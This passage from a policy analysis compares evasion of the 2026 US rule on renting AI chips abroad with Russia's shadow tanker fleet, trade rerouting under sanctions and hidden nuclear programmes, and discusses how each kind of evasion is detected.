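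The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever will use the chips. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Chips for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. These are due monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS describes the exemption as covering only the five-country requirement, so an American cloud company in Johor could receive its chips without a licence but would still need one to rent 1,000 H100e to a Chinese developer.

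Data centres inside the United States remain a gap, because chips that stay in the country are not exported. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies may still build data centres there and use them from abroad.

### How lawful customers become evaders

Most chip controls try to reduce an existing group of evaders. This rule also creates new ones, because a contract that was lawful on 18 November can become a breach without either party doing anything. The rule doesn't apply to existing services until February 2027, so a Chinese company still renting 5,000 chips in Malaysia in December 2026 is not yet an evader by the standard used here. BIS claims that some earlier arrangements were already unlawful. This is disputed, but if BIS is right, a few of these companies were already evaders before the rule.

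A customer above the threshold can cut its rental to less than 760 H100e, or move its work to China or to an American data centre. Its current data centre can apply for a licence, which means disclosing the customer to BIS. The customer can also stay and hide its identity, with or without the operator's help. The table shows an invented market of 100 Chinese companies, each renting above the threshold.

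| Response | Companies | H100e rented before | H100e rented after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs only exempt recommender systems | 30 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Cuts its rental below the threshold | 25 | 25,000 | 15,000 |
| Leaves | 25 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Gets a licence | 10 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Hides | 10 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Total | 100 | 400,000 | 290,000 |

The control has done much of what BIS wanted. Excluding the exempt companies, unlicensed rental falls from 280,000 H100e to 90,000. But the number of evaders rises from zero to 10, and the volume they use rises from zero to 75,000 H100e, so the rule would look like a failure if judged by the number of evaders.

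Licensing decisions also affect the number of evaders. If BIS refused all ten applications and five of the refused companies hid, there would be 15 evaders using 115,000 H100e. Those five would at least be easy to suspect, since BIS would have their names on file.

Whether a company hides probably depends on what it stands to lose. A large internet group with foreign shareholders and American suppliers has good reasons to give up the rented chips or have its provider apply for a licence. A young AI developer whose next model depends on those chips has fewer alternatives, and buyers for the Chinese military can't expect a licence.

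Companies that start hiding in February will mostly be beginners, and their providers will have their old contracts, invoices and contact details. If a Chinese tenant gives up 5,000 chips on a Friday and an unknown Singaporean company takes the same 5,000 on Monday, the provider has an obvious reason to ask whether the two are connected. Customers who were already renting through intermediaries before the rule left no such record. The first cases under the rule may therefore be easy to detect, and a later fall in cases would be as hard to interpret as a fall in smuggling cases.

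### What a cloud provider can see

A chip seller sees an order, a payment, a delivery address and the buyer's stated use. After delivery it usually sees nothing, unless an auditor visits or the chip reports its location. A cloud provider deals with its customer throughout the rental. It receives monthly payments and can see where people log in from, how many chips they use and when.

The provider can also stop the service soon after misuse is detected, if it is willing to. A provider in Johor can close an account the same day, whereas an official who learns that a smuggled server is running in Shenzhen can do little about it. But the provider may itself be the suspect, as in the Megaspeed investigation.

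Ownership is harder to verify than payment or use. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. A provider can ask for company records, but it is no better able than a chip seller to prove that the named owner is the real one. Know-your-customer checks at a cloud company work best when the provider combines the documents with what it can observe. For example, a self-described Thai logistics business whose engineers log in mainly during Beijing office hours warrants further checks, although Beijing is only an hour ahead of Bangkok and many honest firms employ engineers in China.

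Usage patterns can also help a provider check a customer's claim to the recommender exemption. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while the load on a shop's recommender rises and falls with the number of shoppers. The provider could often see that difference in power use and network traffic without reading the customer's data. Telling a recommender from a chatbot would be much harder, because both respond to users through the day.

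Some providers see much less than this. A tenant that leases a whole building may run its own software on bare machines and encrypt everything that leaves them. The provider then knows little beyond how much electricity the tenant uses. It may also depend on that tenant for most of its income, which would discourage it from asking questions.

Nvidia now requires neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to hand over lists of their customers and how much capacity each one needs before it will allocate them any chips, according to a report in The Information that Faisal (2026) relayed in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. One provider can't see what its customer rents elsewhere, but a chip seller with lists from dozens of providers might. The lists contain only what the neoclouds know or choose to write down, and Nvidia has not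 published the requirement.

### Splitting a rental to stay below the threshold

Any threshold gives people a reason to stay just under it. Some bank customers, for example, split deposits to avoid a report. Similarly, a company that wants 5,000 H100e could rent about 700 at each of several data centres under different names.

Some of this may be lawful. Morrison Foerster describes the count as adding up linked data centres, and two sites that belong to unrelated operators and share no workload don't appear to be linked. A customer that rents below the limit at each site might be using a gap in the rule rather than evading it. If the customer connects the sites so that they work as one system, they start to look like linked data centres, and the total across both sites counts towards the limit.

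Some computing work is harder to split than other work. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, so distance between them slows training. Running a finished model is easy to split because each user's question is a separate task. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train their models at home and run them overseas, which would fit this difference.

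Splitting also creates more accounts, and accounts with the same customer behind them tend to share something, such as a source of money, a director, an administrator, an unusual piece of software or the large files they move. They may also cluster at an odd size. If providers normally have about as many customers renting 800 H100e as 700, many new customers at 700 and hardly any at 800 would suggest that people are choosing their orders to fit the rule, although some would just be honest customers who had cut back.

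Suppose each account has a 2% chance of exposing its real user. A customer that needs 5,000 H100e has to open seven accounts, which gives it a 13% chance of being exposed. A customer that needs 100,000 has to open 132, which raises the chance to 93%. This supports the exposure argument, because the biggest evaders leave the most evidence. But if a capable state-backed customer can cut the chance per account to 0.2% by using separate staff and money for each, its chance of exposure across 132 accounts falls to 23%. These figures are invented and assume that the accounts are independent. In practice, one discovery often leads to the others, but only if somebody can compare accounts across providers, and a provider in Malaysia has no routine way to compare its customer list with that of a competitor in Brazil.

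### The first weeks of the rule

There is no evidence yet on whether the rule has changed how many people evade the controls, how much compute they use or how often they get caught. At the start of December 2026 the rule was barely two weeks old, and existing services were still within their 90 days. The early reports describe what sellers, lenders and data centres did, mostly out of caution.

Sellers of Nvidia chips have told neoclouds that they won't supply them if they rent any of the resulting capacity to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report covered in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). This is much stricter than the rule, which allows small rentals, recommender systems and licensed services. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop shipping them to Malaysia, Singapore,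 Thailand and Indonesia, and that banks have frozen loans for related projects.

Such caution could help investigators, since evaders would have fewer lawful Chinese customers to hide among. It could also hinder them. A Chinese retailer that is entitled to rent chips for its recommendation system, but finds that no provider will take it, also has a reason to conceal its nationality. It would then look just like an evader without breaching the American rule, and investigators would waste time on it.

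Thousands of B300s have come up for resale since the rule took effect, many of them meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Rental prices for the chip have fallen by about 7% in a month. Cheaper rental abroad benefits customers who hide their identity as well as honest ones, and the resold chips could also supply smugglers. The new licence requirement covers transfers within Malaysia or Thailand, but it can be enforced only if someone notices the sale.

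Buyers may have begun shifting from rental to smuggling before the rule. By 9 November, Nvidia's limit on Chinese tenants was already making rental harder to get. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that day that black-market prices for B300 racks had surged to $2.8 million. The increase fits Tang and Tran's forecast, though a shortage of permitted cards at the time may also have contributed.

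John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule as "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). China threatened countermeasures.

The doubts about enforcement are more specific. BIS must enforce 132 pages of rules that it issued without prior public comment and, by its own account, at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which wrote them. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told reporters he had never seen such a thing. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS published no country-by-country evidence for choosing these five countries and doesn't explain how it will measure success.

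Chatham House, a London research institute, had argued months earlier in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that people will get around any single point of control. It recommended several layers of control, including checks on who uses advanced systems through the cloud, and warned that gaps open up where countries act alone. The rule adds such a layer, but Washington imposed it alone. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing, which gives their governments a reason to help. A Malaysian official would still have to decide whether the tenants of a local data centre are worth investigating when the data centre has broken no Malaysian law.

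## Russia's oil tankers and rerouted goods under sanctions

Since 2022 Western governments have restricted Russia's oil exports and its imports of technology, and the Russian state has openly helped people get around the rules. Tankers are much easier to count than smuggled chips, so the oil trade shows more clearly what happens when controls tighten on state-backed evaders.

### The price cap and the ships outside it

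On 5 December 2022 the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia capped the price of Russian crude oil at $60 a barrel. Their companies could still ship and insure Russian crude to other countries, but only if the buyer paid no more than the cap. The governments wanted Russia to earn less while its oil kept reaching the market. They had leverage because twelve insurance clubs, most based in countries that joined the cap, cover about 95% of the world's tankers.

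Russia could sell oil above the cap if it didn't use those companies, and a "shadow fleet" formed to carry it. The fleet consists mostly of old tankers with hidden owners and little-known insurers. Fernández-Villaverde, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Charting the Uncharted*, explain why such ships suit this trade. An owner loses less if a government seizes an old tanker, and a small operator attracts less scrutiny than a large one. Hidden ownership also makes it hard for a bank or a port to connect a tanker with a blacklisted company.

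A tanker that carried oil priced at $80 a barrel without using any Western service didn't breach the price cap, and many of these ships were at first using this legal loophole. Western governments have since tried to close it by listing ships by name, which bars their own companies from dealing with them. Chinese ports aren't bound by these lists, though their operators may fear American penalties.

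Paperwork pushed some trade into the shadow fleet even when the oil complied with the price cap. Russian crude sold for less than the $60 cap in the first half of 2023, but anyone using Western insurers still had to certify the price. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues think many exporters left the system to avoid this.

### How researchers find ships that go silent

Large ships on international voyages must broadcast their identity, position and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). A crew that wants to hide a port call can switch the transmitter off, which researchers call dark shipping. Dark ships and the shadow fleet overlap, but a shadow fleet tanker may broadcast its position all the way to China.

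Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues used over 330 million ship-tracking (AIS) records, covering about 2,160 crude oil tankers a year from 2017 to 2023. They had no reliable list of sanctions-evading ships to train a program on, so they scored how suspicious each voyage looked and used an algorithm to sort the ships into two groups.

A voyage scores 1 if it starts or ends at a port in a country already under sanctions. For any other voyage, the program checks for two signs. The first is a gap between the ship's signals that is longer than 99% of that ship's gaps, and during which it could have visited such a port or met another ship that wasn't sending signals. The second is odd movement, such as low or erratic speed or a long detour. A voyage with both signs scores 1, a voyage with one scores 0.5, and a voyage with neither scores 0.

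To estimate whether two silent ships could have met, the program extends each ship's path along its last known heading and finds where the paths cross. It then calculates the average speed the ships would have needed to reach that point and return to where their signals reappeared. If they needed 6 knots and 20% of all recorded tanker speeds are lower than that, the meeting gets a plausibility score of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

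The algorithm combines each ship's average voyage score with its age, the size of its operator's fleet, the inspection record of its flag, and how often it sits almost still for two weeks. To sort the ships into two groups, it places two centres among them, assigns each ship to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its ships, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Ships in the more suspicious group count as dark.

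On this measure the dark fleet averaged 555 tankers, about a quarter of the world's crude tankers, and carried 9.3 million tonnes of crude a month from Iran, Russia, Venezuela and Syria. An earlier version of *Charting the Uncharted* put the monthly total at 7.8 million tonnes. In the later version, the 9.3 million tonnes is given as both nearly half of recorded seaborne crude exports and 7% of all recorded crude exports. Since most crude travels by sea, the UN's seaborne records must be very incomplete, so the 7% is the safer comparison.

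The dark fleet was almost the same size at the end of 2023 as in 2018, when America reimposed sanctions on Iran. But the volume of sanctioned oil on dark ships more than doubled after the price cap, and silent voyages near Iran became rarer as tankers moved to Russian ports. Russia seems to have hired experienced evaders instead of training new ones. However, an algorithm that always sorts ships into two groups will label one "dark" even if no ship is evading sanctions, so the steady fleet size is weaker evidence than the change of routes.

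The only test of accuracy uses 25 ships that journalists and shipping analysts had already named as dark, covering 42 ship-years. The program classified the ship as dark in 35 of the 42 (83.3%), and in 23 when it used only age, operator and flag, without the voyage data. In two of the seven ship-years it missed, the ship had no AIS data. The program also leaves out about 700 crude tankers a year that never broadcast, some of which are merely out of service.

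Nobody has tested how often the program wrongly flags a tanker that isn't dark. If it catches 83% of dark tankers and never flags one wrongly, the 555 it flagged imply about 670 dark tankers. If it wrongly flags 10% of the tankers that aren't dark, there are only about 460 dark ones, and about 170 of the 555 were flagged by mistake. The 83% may also be too high for the whole fleet, because the test used ships that others had already found.

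Radar satellites can check trade without relying on ships' transmitters. In *Watching Trade from Space*, Jung (2026) measured how much moved at Russian ports between satellite passes and compared this with AIS-based estimates of trade. The two records rose and fell together for three years before the 2022 invasion. Afterwards, the AIS figures for Baltic and Black Sea ports fell by about 48%, while the radar estimate rose by about 7%. The gap is borderline statistically significant (p = 0.063 for tonnage and 0.040 for port calls), and Jung doesn't estimate the volume of the missing trade. This kind of radar shows that a port is busy but not which ships are using it.

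A crew can also broadcast a false position, which leaves no suspicious gap in the ship's track. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, searched the tracks of more than 367,000 vessels over about ten weeks for impossible movements, such as speeds above 60 knots or positions on land. They estimate that between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships were faking their positions. The range is wide because the lower figure counts only ships with sustained anomalies, while the higher one includes ships with a single impossible position. The search is harder in the Black Sea, where counterfeit GPS signals, probably sent by armed forces, shifted the reported positions of between 902 and 2,297 vessels. An honest ship near Novorossiysk can therefore appear to be faking its position.

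### Ship lists and changes of flag

In October 2026 the shadow fleet carried 3.6 million barrels a day, about two thirds of Russia's seaborne oil exports, according to the *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) from KSE Institute, a research institute in Kyiv. The institute counted 184 shadow tankers carrying Russian crude or oil products that month, 93% of them more than 15 years old. This count covers a single month and only ships carrying Russian oil, so it can't be compared with the worldwide figure of 555.

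On 10 January 2025 the United States listed 183 ships, most of them tankers, in the largest single round of listings. Dozens dropped anchor within days because Indian and Chinese buyers feared American penalties. The European Union had listed almost 600 ships by the end of that year. Far fewer ships than that now carry Russian oil in any one month, so many listed ships must be idle, between cargoes, scrapped or working for someone else. The listed ships that do carry Russian oil have found new legal cover.

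A merchant ship needs a flag, meaning registration in a country whose law applies on board. Other countries generally can't board it on the high seas without that country's consent. A ship without a flag is stateless, and a coastal state has much more freedom to board it. Western governments therefore pressed small flag states to remove shadow tankers from their registers. Cameroon removed more than 30, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia Expands Flagged Tanker Fleet Amid Sanctions* (2026).

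Some owners responded by falsely claiming a registration, known as flying a false flag. Others registered their tankers in another country that would accept them. KSE Institute found 41 tankers that had carried Russian oil under the flag of Equatorial Guinea since December 2025. Twenty of them had previously been flagged in Cameroon or Sierra Leone, and twelve of the 41 have already changed flags again, mostly to Russia's.

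The Russian register has become the main refuge for sanctioned ships. It grew from 280 vessels to 382 between January 2025 and June 2026, according to *Russian flag refuge* (2026) from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA). FleetLeaks' *Russia's Ship Registry Grows by 36% Amid Sanctions Pressure* (2026) reports that more than half of the newcomers had flown a false flag at some point after being sanctioned. Another 86 ships joined between July and early October 2026, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026).

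The table shows how much the fleet changed in a year. The first two rows are calculated from KSE Institute's figures and growth rates, and the others come from Wickenden (2026), in *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*.

| | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow fleet exports, million barrels a day | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Share of Russia's seaborne oil exports | 58% | 67% |
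| Shadow vessels under false flags | 112 | 40 |
| Russian-flagged shadow tankers delivering oil | 20 | 62 |
| Share of the shadow fleet's oil under the Russian flag | 6% | 47% |

The fleet carried more oil than before even though its use of false flags fell 64%, so the fall does not show that most evaders gave up. Its owners switched to a genuine flag, which makes the ships easier to identify but riskier to board.

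Russia protects the ships in other ways. Russian companies insured 42% of the shadow tankers in October, and Russian warships have begun to escort tankers on the route through the Danish straits and the English Channel, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026). It is harder to show that the state directs the fleet as a whole, because Chinese managers handle more of its oil than Russian managers do. But state-controlled Rosneft was the leading seller of that oil, so the Russian government is at least a major customer of the fleet.

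### Seeing a ship and stopping it

In October 2026, tankers under sanctions carried 60% of Russia's seaborne oil, while shadow tankers not yet under sanctions carried about 3%. About 95% of the shadow fleet's trade by volume therefore travelled on ships that at least one government had already identified by name. No enforcement agency could expect to detect smuggled chips at that rate.

European authorities intercepted a very small share of shadow tanker voyages. They boarded and detained some 13 tankers in the first half of 2026, according to FleetLeaks' *Europe's Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships Yields Results* (2026). The October figures average about 600,000 barrels per shadow tanker, or roughly one cargo a month. At that rate, 184 tankers would make about 1,100 voyages in six months, and 13 detentions would be about 1% of them. If all 13 had sailed from the Baltic, where 68 shadow tankers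 loaded in October, the rate would be about 3% of Baltic voyages.

The exposure argument predicts fairly well that the tankers would become more conspicuous, since pressure on flag states left them with fewer places to hide. It fails to predict whether they would be stopped, because a British officer who boards a Russian-flagged tanker with a warship nearby risks much worse than the lawsuit that could follow from boarding a stateless one.

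Western governments may also have enforced the sanctions weakly partly to avoid raising oil prices, as Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues suggest. In their model, dark shipping keeps world oil prices steady by letting Russia move over 30% of its European supply to China, where the extra oil lowers prices. With strict enforcement, Russia moves less than 20% and the world price rises. If so, the 1% rate is partly a choice and doesn't show how many ships a determined coalition could stop.

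French troops boarded the tanker Tagor in the Mediterranean in May 2026, and British forces seized the Smyrtos in the English Channel a month later. By October, the share of the shadow fleet's deliveries carried by falsely flagged tankers had fallen to 3%. The fall suggests that other owners noticed the two operations, though some of it may reflect Russia's new willingness to register the ships.

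Russia also had to accept lower prices. Its finance ministry put the average price of Urals, the main Russian export crude, at about $49 a barrel in January 2023, when the Brent benchmark was above $80. The European embargo and the longer journey to Asia account for part of that discount, so the price cap does not explain all of it. Sellers also had to pay tanker operators a premium for the risk.

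The sanctions look less effective when judged by Russia's revenue in 2026. Russia earned €352 million a day from seaborne crude in October, the most in any month since at least January 2022, according to Wickenden. High world prices explain much of this, but a fully enforced cap of $30 a barrel on crude, with lower caps on oil products, would still have cut that month's seaborne oil revenue by a quarter.

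Russia lost more voyages to drone attacks than to sanctions on individual ships. Its ports loaded 38% less refined oil in October 2026 than a year earlier. Tuapse, once its fourth-largest port for oil products, has loaded none since August after months of drone attacks. The danger also drives away lawful shippers. Loadings on EU-owned tankers fell by 46% between the first and second halves of September, and their owners pulled back from the Black Sea, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia Shifts Oil Exports to Sanctioned Tankers in September* (2026). The shadow fleet's share of exports can therefore rise because lawful shippers leave, even if the fleet carries no more oil than before.

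### Goods lost on the way through Russia

The sanctions on Russia's imports are closer to chip controls, because the sellers are mostly in countries that enforce the rules. The best-known study of how buyers got around them is *The Eurasian Roundabout* by Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, which they expanded as *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (2024). They used monthly trade records from 2017 to 2023 for several thousand types of goods.

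One study compared trade in sanctioned goods with trade in other goods, trade before March 2022 with trade after it, and trade with Russia or its neighbours with trade with the rest of the world. Combining these comparisons removes changes that would have happened anyway, such as a general rise in demand for machinery. EU and UK exports to Russia more than halved. Their exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which belong to a customs union with Russia, rose by 20% to 45% relative to other goods.

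About half of the abnormal exports to those three countries never appeared in their import records. A seller could declare that a machine was going to Kazakhstan by road through Russia, then leave it in Russia. This method is especially easy because the lawful route passes through the forbidden country. Records of servers sent from Malaysia to China show a similar mismatch.

For every €100 fall in direct exports of sanctioned goods, exports to the three neighbours rose by only about €10, and perhaps €5 of that disappeared in transit. The replacement rate was much higher for hundreds of individual products, so sanctions can fail almost completely to keep out a particular component even when the average rate is 10%.

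Russian customs records show a similar loss. In *Trade Sanctions*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) found that imports of the banned products from the countries that banned them fell by 55%. But Russia could often buy similar products elsewhere. In *Working Around Sanctions*, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) found that suppliers in countries that had not imposed sanctions fully replaced the lost trade in a third of sanctioned products and two thirds of strategic ones.

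Much of that replacement was not evasion. A Chinese firm selling its own pumps to Russia breaks no European rule, but a Turkish trader reselling German pumps there may well be helping someone break one. *Escaping Protectionism*, by Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner, separates the two in its model and finds substantial imports of goods from sanctioning countries through intermediary hubs.

There were many intermediaries. Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2024) examined Russian import records that include brand names and found that much of the trade in Western brands moved along new routes. Many firms began importing these brands for the first time, and the market became less concentrated, which is the opposite of what the exposure argument predicts. The sanctions removed a few large, visible sellers, which left room for many newcomers.

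Those newcomers didn't need much skill, because the Russian state welcomed them and the border with Kazakhstan was open. The lower concentration was also among importers inside Russia, whom Western courts can't easily reach. There is less evidence on whether the suppliers in third countries were equally small.

Closing one route seems to have helped. The EU banned the transit of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, through Russia in February 2023, and the missing trade in those goods then fell somewhat relative to other goods. Rerouting was also weaker for products that usually need bank finance, which suggests that cautious banks helped enforce the sanctions.

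But ordinary chips still reach Russia. The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia's Wartime Trade* describes Western microchips entering Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan as civilian goods before going on to Russia. Central Asian exports of some of the goods most important to weapons makers reportedly rose in 2025.

### What the evasion cost, and how Russia hid the records

Russian buyers paid more for imported goods. Prices for a typical Western brand had risen by about 25% by the second half of 2023. Emlinger and Lefebvre found that Russia's import prices jumped by 15.7% between the first and second quarters of 2022, and that more expensive new suppliers did not cause the increase. In *From sanctions to price surges*, Korhonen and Simola found that sanctioned goods became more expensive even when they came from countries that had not imposed sanctions.

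*Russia Pays China a Growing Premium for War-Critical Technology* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) gives the highest estimate: Russia paid China a premium of about 300% in 2025, or roughly four times the comparison price, for goods critical to the war, including ordinary chips. The premium across all suppliers was considerably lower, and KSE Institute warns that such estimates depend heavily on the method. A high premium shows that the controls hurt Russia, but it also funds more intermediaries. An army that needs a few thousand cheap chips for missiles can probably afford the premium.

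This trade is getting harder for outsiders to measure. Russia's customs data have been incomplete since 2023, so analysts rely on reports from its trading partners, and Western pressure gives those partners a reason to conceal the trade. KSE Institute thinks the resulting figures are almost certainly too low. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, found that codes for many sanctioned products disappeared from the customs records at the end of 2024, although companies dealing in those products continued to operate. It still traced $5.7 billion of sanctioned imports in the first quarter of 2025.

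A government can therefore lower the detection rate without any trader becoming more skilled. The apparent decline in rerouting from mid-2023 may also overstate the real decline. New transit rules and the threat of penalties on intermediaries probably reduced rerouting somewhat, but traders may also have concealed it better.

### How chips differ from oil

Every cargo of exported oil needs a new voyage, so even a small risk of capture adds up. A tanker that sails monthly with a 1% risk per voyage has an 11% chance of being captured within a year and a 45% chance within five. A chip has to be smuggled only once and can then work for years in a building that foreign officials can't enter. Adding a tanker to a sanctions list can still affect its next voyage, but identifying a chip already in Shenzhen affects only the next order.

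Chips are also far easier than oil to move unseen. At $100 a barrel, 600,000 barrels of oil are worth $60 million. The same money would buy about 2,200 H200s at the reported Chinese price, or some 280 servers. One large cargo plane could carry them all, and they would not be visible in satellite images.

Russia owns its oil and needs only a ship and a willing buyer to sell it. China has to get the most advanced American chips from companies subject to American law, and few factories make them. A government can block a chip from leaving the lawful supply chain, but it can't stop Russia from shipping oil out of its own port at Primorsk. Military buyers of ordinary chips can evade controls more easily than AI developers because they need smaller quantities of much more common parts.

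Rented compute is more like the oil trade, because the customer has to keep paying and connecting every month, and the provider can close the account. The tanker fleet shows that if a government chose to shield such a service, the data centre might keep running even if everyone knew which one it was.

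## Nuclear procurement networks and the states that remained

Nine states have nuclear weapons, although many more could build them. For about fifty years the United States has threatened to punish countries that try to, and the main exporting countries have restricted sales of the equipment needed. Nearly all the evaders were governments, often buying through private traders, so their history shows how state-directed evaders respond when controls tighten.

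### Why sanctions on nuclear programmes seem to fail

American sanctions have rarely stopped a nuclear weapons programme that was already under way. In his 2018 book *Stopping the Bomb*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller counts 3 successes in 22 cases, or 14%. Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) debate the book with him in *Roundtable XI-9*.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argued earlier that a successful threat of sanctions would produce such a low rate. In the late 1970s Congress made the threat believable by passing laws to penalise countries that pursued the bomb. Leaders who depend on American trade, aid or troops foresee the loss and don't start, so the sanctions fall on leaders who have little to lose and fail for the same reason the threat did.

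Suppose 20 states want the bomb, and sanctions would stop the 15 that depend on the United States but not the other 5. If no state expects sanctions, all 20 start programmes and sanctions end 15 of them, a success rate of 75%. If all of them expect sanctions, perhaps 14 of the 15 never start, and one misjudges the risk and starts anyway. Sanctions then stop one programme out of six, or 17%. Five programmes survive either way, but the policy looks far worse in the second case.

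Miller's doctoral thesis (2014) offers a real-world test of the composition effect from the invented chip market. Using a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and a new list of American sanctions episodes, Miller reports that states dependent on the United States became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after the laws passed, and that this largely accounts for the decline in new programmes. According to Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started a programme between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so over the next three decades.

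The exceptions also fit this explanation. South Korea and Taiwan depended heavily on the United States, but they had started their weapons programs before the sanctions laws existed and so hadn't expected sanctions. Both gave way. Iraq and Iran backed down, Iran only for a time, after many countries joined the sanctions and they cost more than either had expected. These are four countries, so the figure of three successes must depend on what counts as a success.

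The effect of sanctions is hard to isolate because other controls tightened in the same years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970, and the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group a few years later. Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was in force but the sanctions laws were not. The suppliers' rules should also have restrained every country, yet the countries that stopped launching programmes were those aligned with the United States. This is a good reply, but it depends on so few events that counting one or two programmes differently could change the conclusion.

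Two reviewers in Saunders and colleagues raise further doubts. Jayita Sarkar points out that Washington often made exceptions, such as giving Pakistan military aid after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 despite knowing about Pakistan's nuclear programme. Julia Macdonald objects that Miller has more evidence of what governments did than of what they thought. Taiwan, for example, may have believed the threat but expected to keep its work secret. Miller accepts that better evidence from inside these governments would help.

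Pressure can also make a government feel less secure and want the bomb more. Petrovics (2018), in *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, analysed more than 8,000 country-year observations from 1945 to 2012 and found that the most common coercive tactics risk more proliferation than they reverse. Miller's main claim is about states that never start a weapons programme, so both findings could be right.

Deterrence also requires that a government be better off if it gives up its weapons programme. Miller argued in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) that Washington had undermined this incentive. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew its leader. Iran was complying with its 2015 nuclear agreement when the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored sanctions. Chip sellers create a milder version of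 this problem when they refuse even the Chinese tenants that the law allows, because those tenants gain nothing from complying.

Miller's explanation sorts states by how much they have to lose, not by their skill at hiding or building things. Libya was insulated from American pressure and ran its programme badly. The nuclear record therefore supports the claim that the remaining evaders will care little about penalties much more strongly than the claim that they will be skilful. Among chip buyers, the large Chinese internet groups are closer to Taiwan's position, and army research institutes are closer to Libya's.

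### How often hiding worked

In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017), the political scientist Vipin Narang distinguishes four ways a government can pursue nuclear weapons. A hedging state develops civilian technology that would shorten the path to a bomb later. A sprinting state builds a bomb openly and as fast as it can. A hiding state works in secret and hopes to finish before anyone can stop it. In sheltered pursuit, a great power tolerates the state's program because it needs the state for some other purpose.

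Several states have tried to develop nuclear weapons in secret, and Narang counts one success. In MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, he says South Africa is "really the only hider that got out of the barn" and attributes this partly to poor American intelligence coverage of the southern hemisphere. In IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017), he explains that hiding a programme makes it less efficient, which slows the work and gives other countries time to find it.

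The best-known hidden programmes came to light in quite different ways.

| Country | How outsiders found out | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | A Soviet satellite spotted a test site in 1977 | It cancelled the test, built six bombs and later dismantled them |
| Taiwan | A senior scientist informed for the CIA and defected in 1988 | It shut down a reactor under American pressure |
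| Iraq | Inspectors searched the country after the 1991 Gulf War | They destroyed the equipment |
| Iran | An opposition group named two secret sites in 2002 | Sanctions, a 2015 agreement, and Israeli and American airstrikes in 2025 |
| Libya | Officials seized a shipment in October 2003 | It gave up the programme two months later |
| Syria | Israeli intelligence found a reactor | Israel bombed it in September 2007 |

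Routine inspections were poor at exposing nuclear programmes. Allison and Herzog (2025) recount in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that international inspectors largely missed Iraq's programme before 1991 because they concentrated on the sites Iraq had declared. Auditors who visit only the data centres on a chip buyer's own list could make the same mistake. Insiders, rival governments and political opponents were better at exposing nuclear programmes, and only Libya's exposure depended on a shipment.

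South Africa's success also depended less on secrecy than Narang's label implies. The Soviet Union told the United States about the test site, and both governments knew enough to protest. South Africa gave up the test but kept building bombs for another decade. Better detection would not have changed much unless someone had been willing to do more to stop the program.

Sheltered states have done much better. Narang's 2022 book *Seeking the Bomb* puts Israel, Pakistan and North Korea in this group, and all three have nuclear weapons. But three cases is a small sample, and a programme that survived can look sheltered in hindsight. A 2017 IndraStra article instead treats North Korea's programme as a secret one, which would double the number of successful hiders.

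In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, the former British diplomat Jenkins gives a broader count of nine states known or suspected to have worked on nuclear weapons in secret after joining the treaty. All but Iraq and Syria gave up well short of a bomb. The count seems to leave out North Korea, which joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. It also leaves out any programmes that nobody ever found. Any such programmes probably failed, because a secret failure could easily stay unknown, whereas a government with a finished bomb usually wants its enemies to suspect it has one.

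Better detection can also move states from hiding to hedging, as Allison and Herzog expect. Three of the six strategies in Narang's book are forms of hedging, according to the Arms Control Association's review, *Seeking the Bomb*. A hedging state may break no rules, so it would drop out of a count of evaders while its ability to build a bomb kept growing.

### The Khan network

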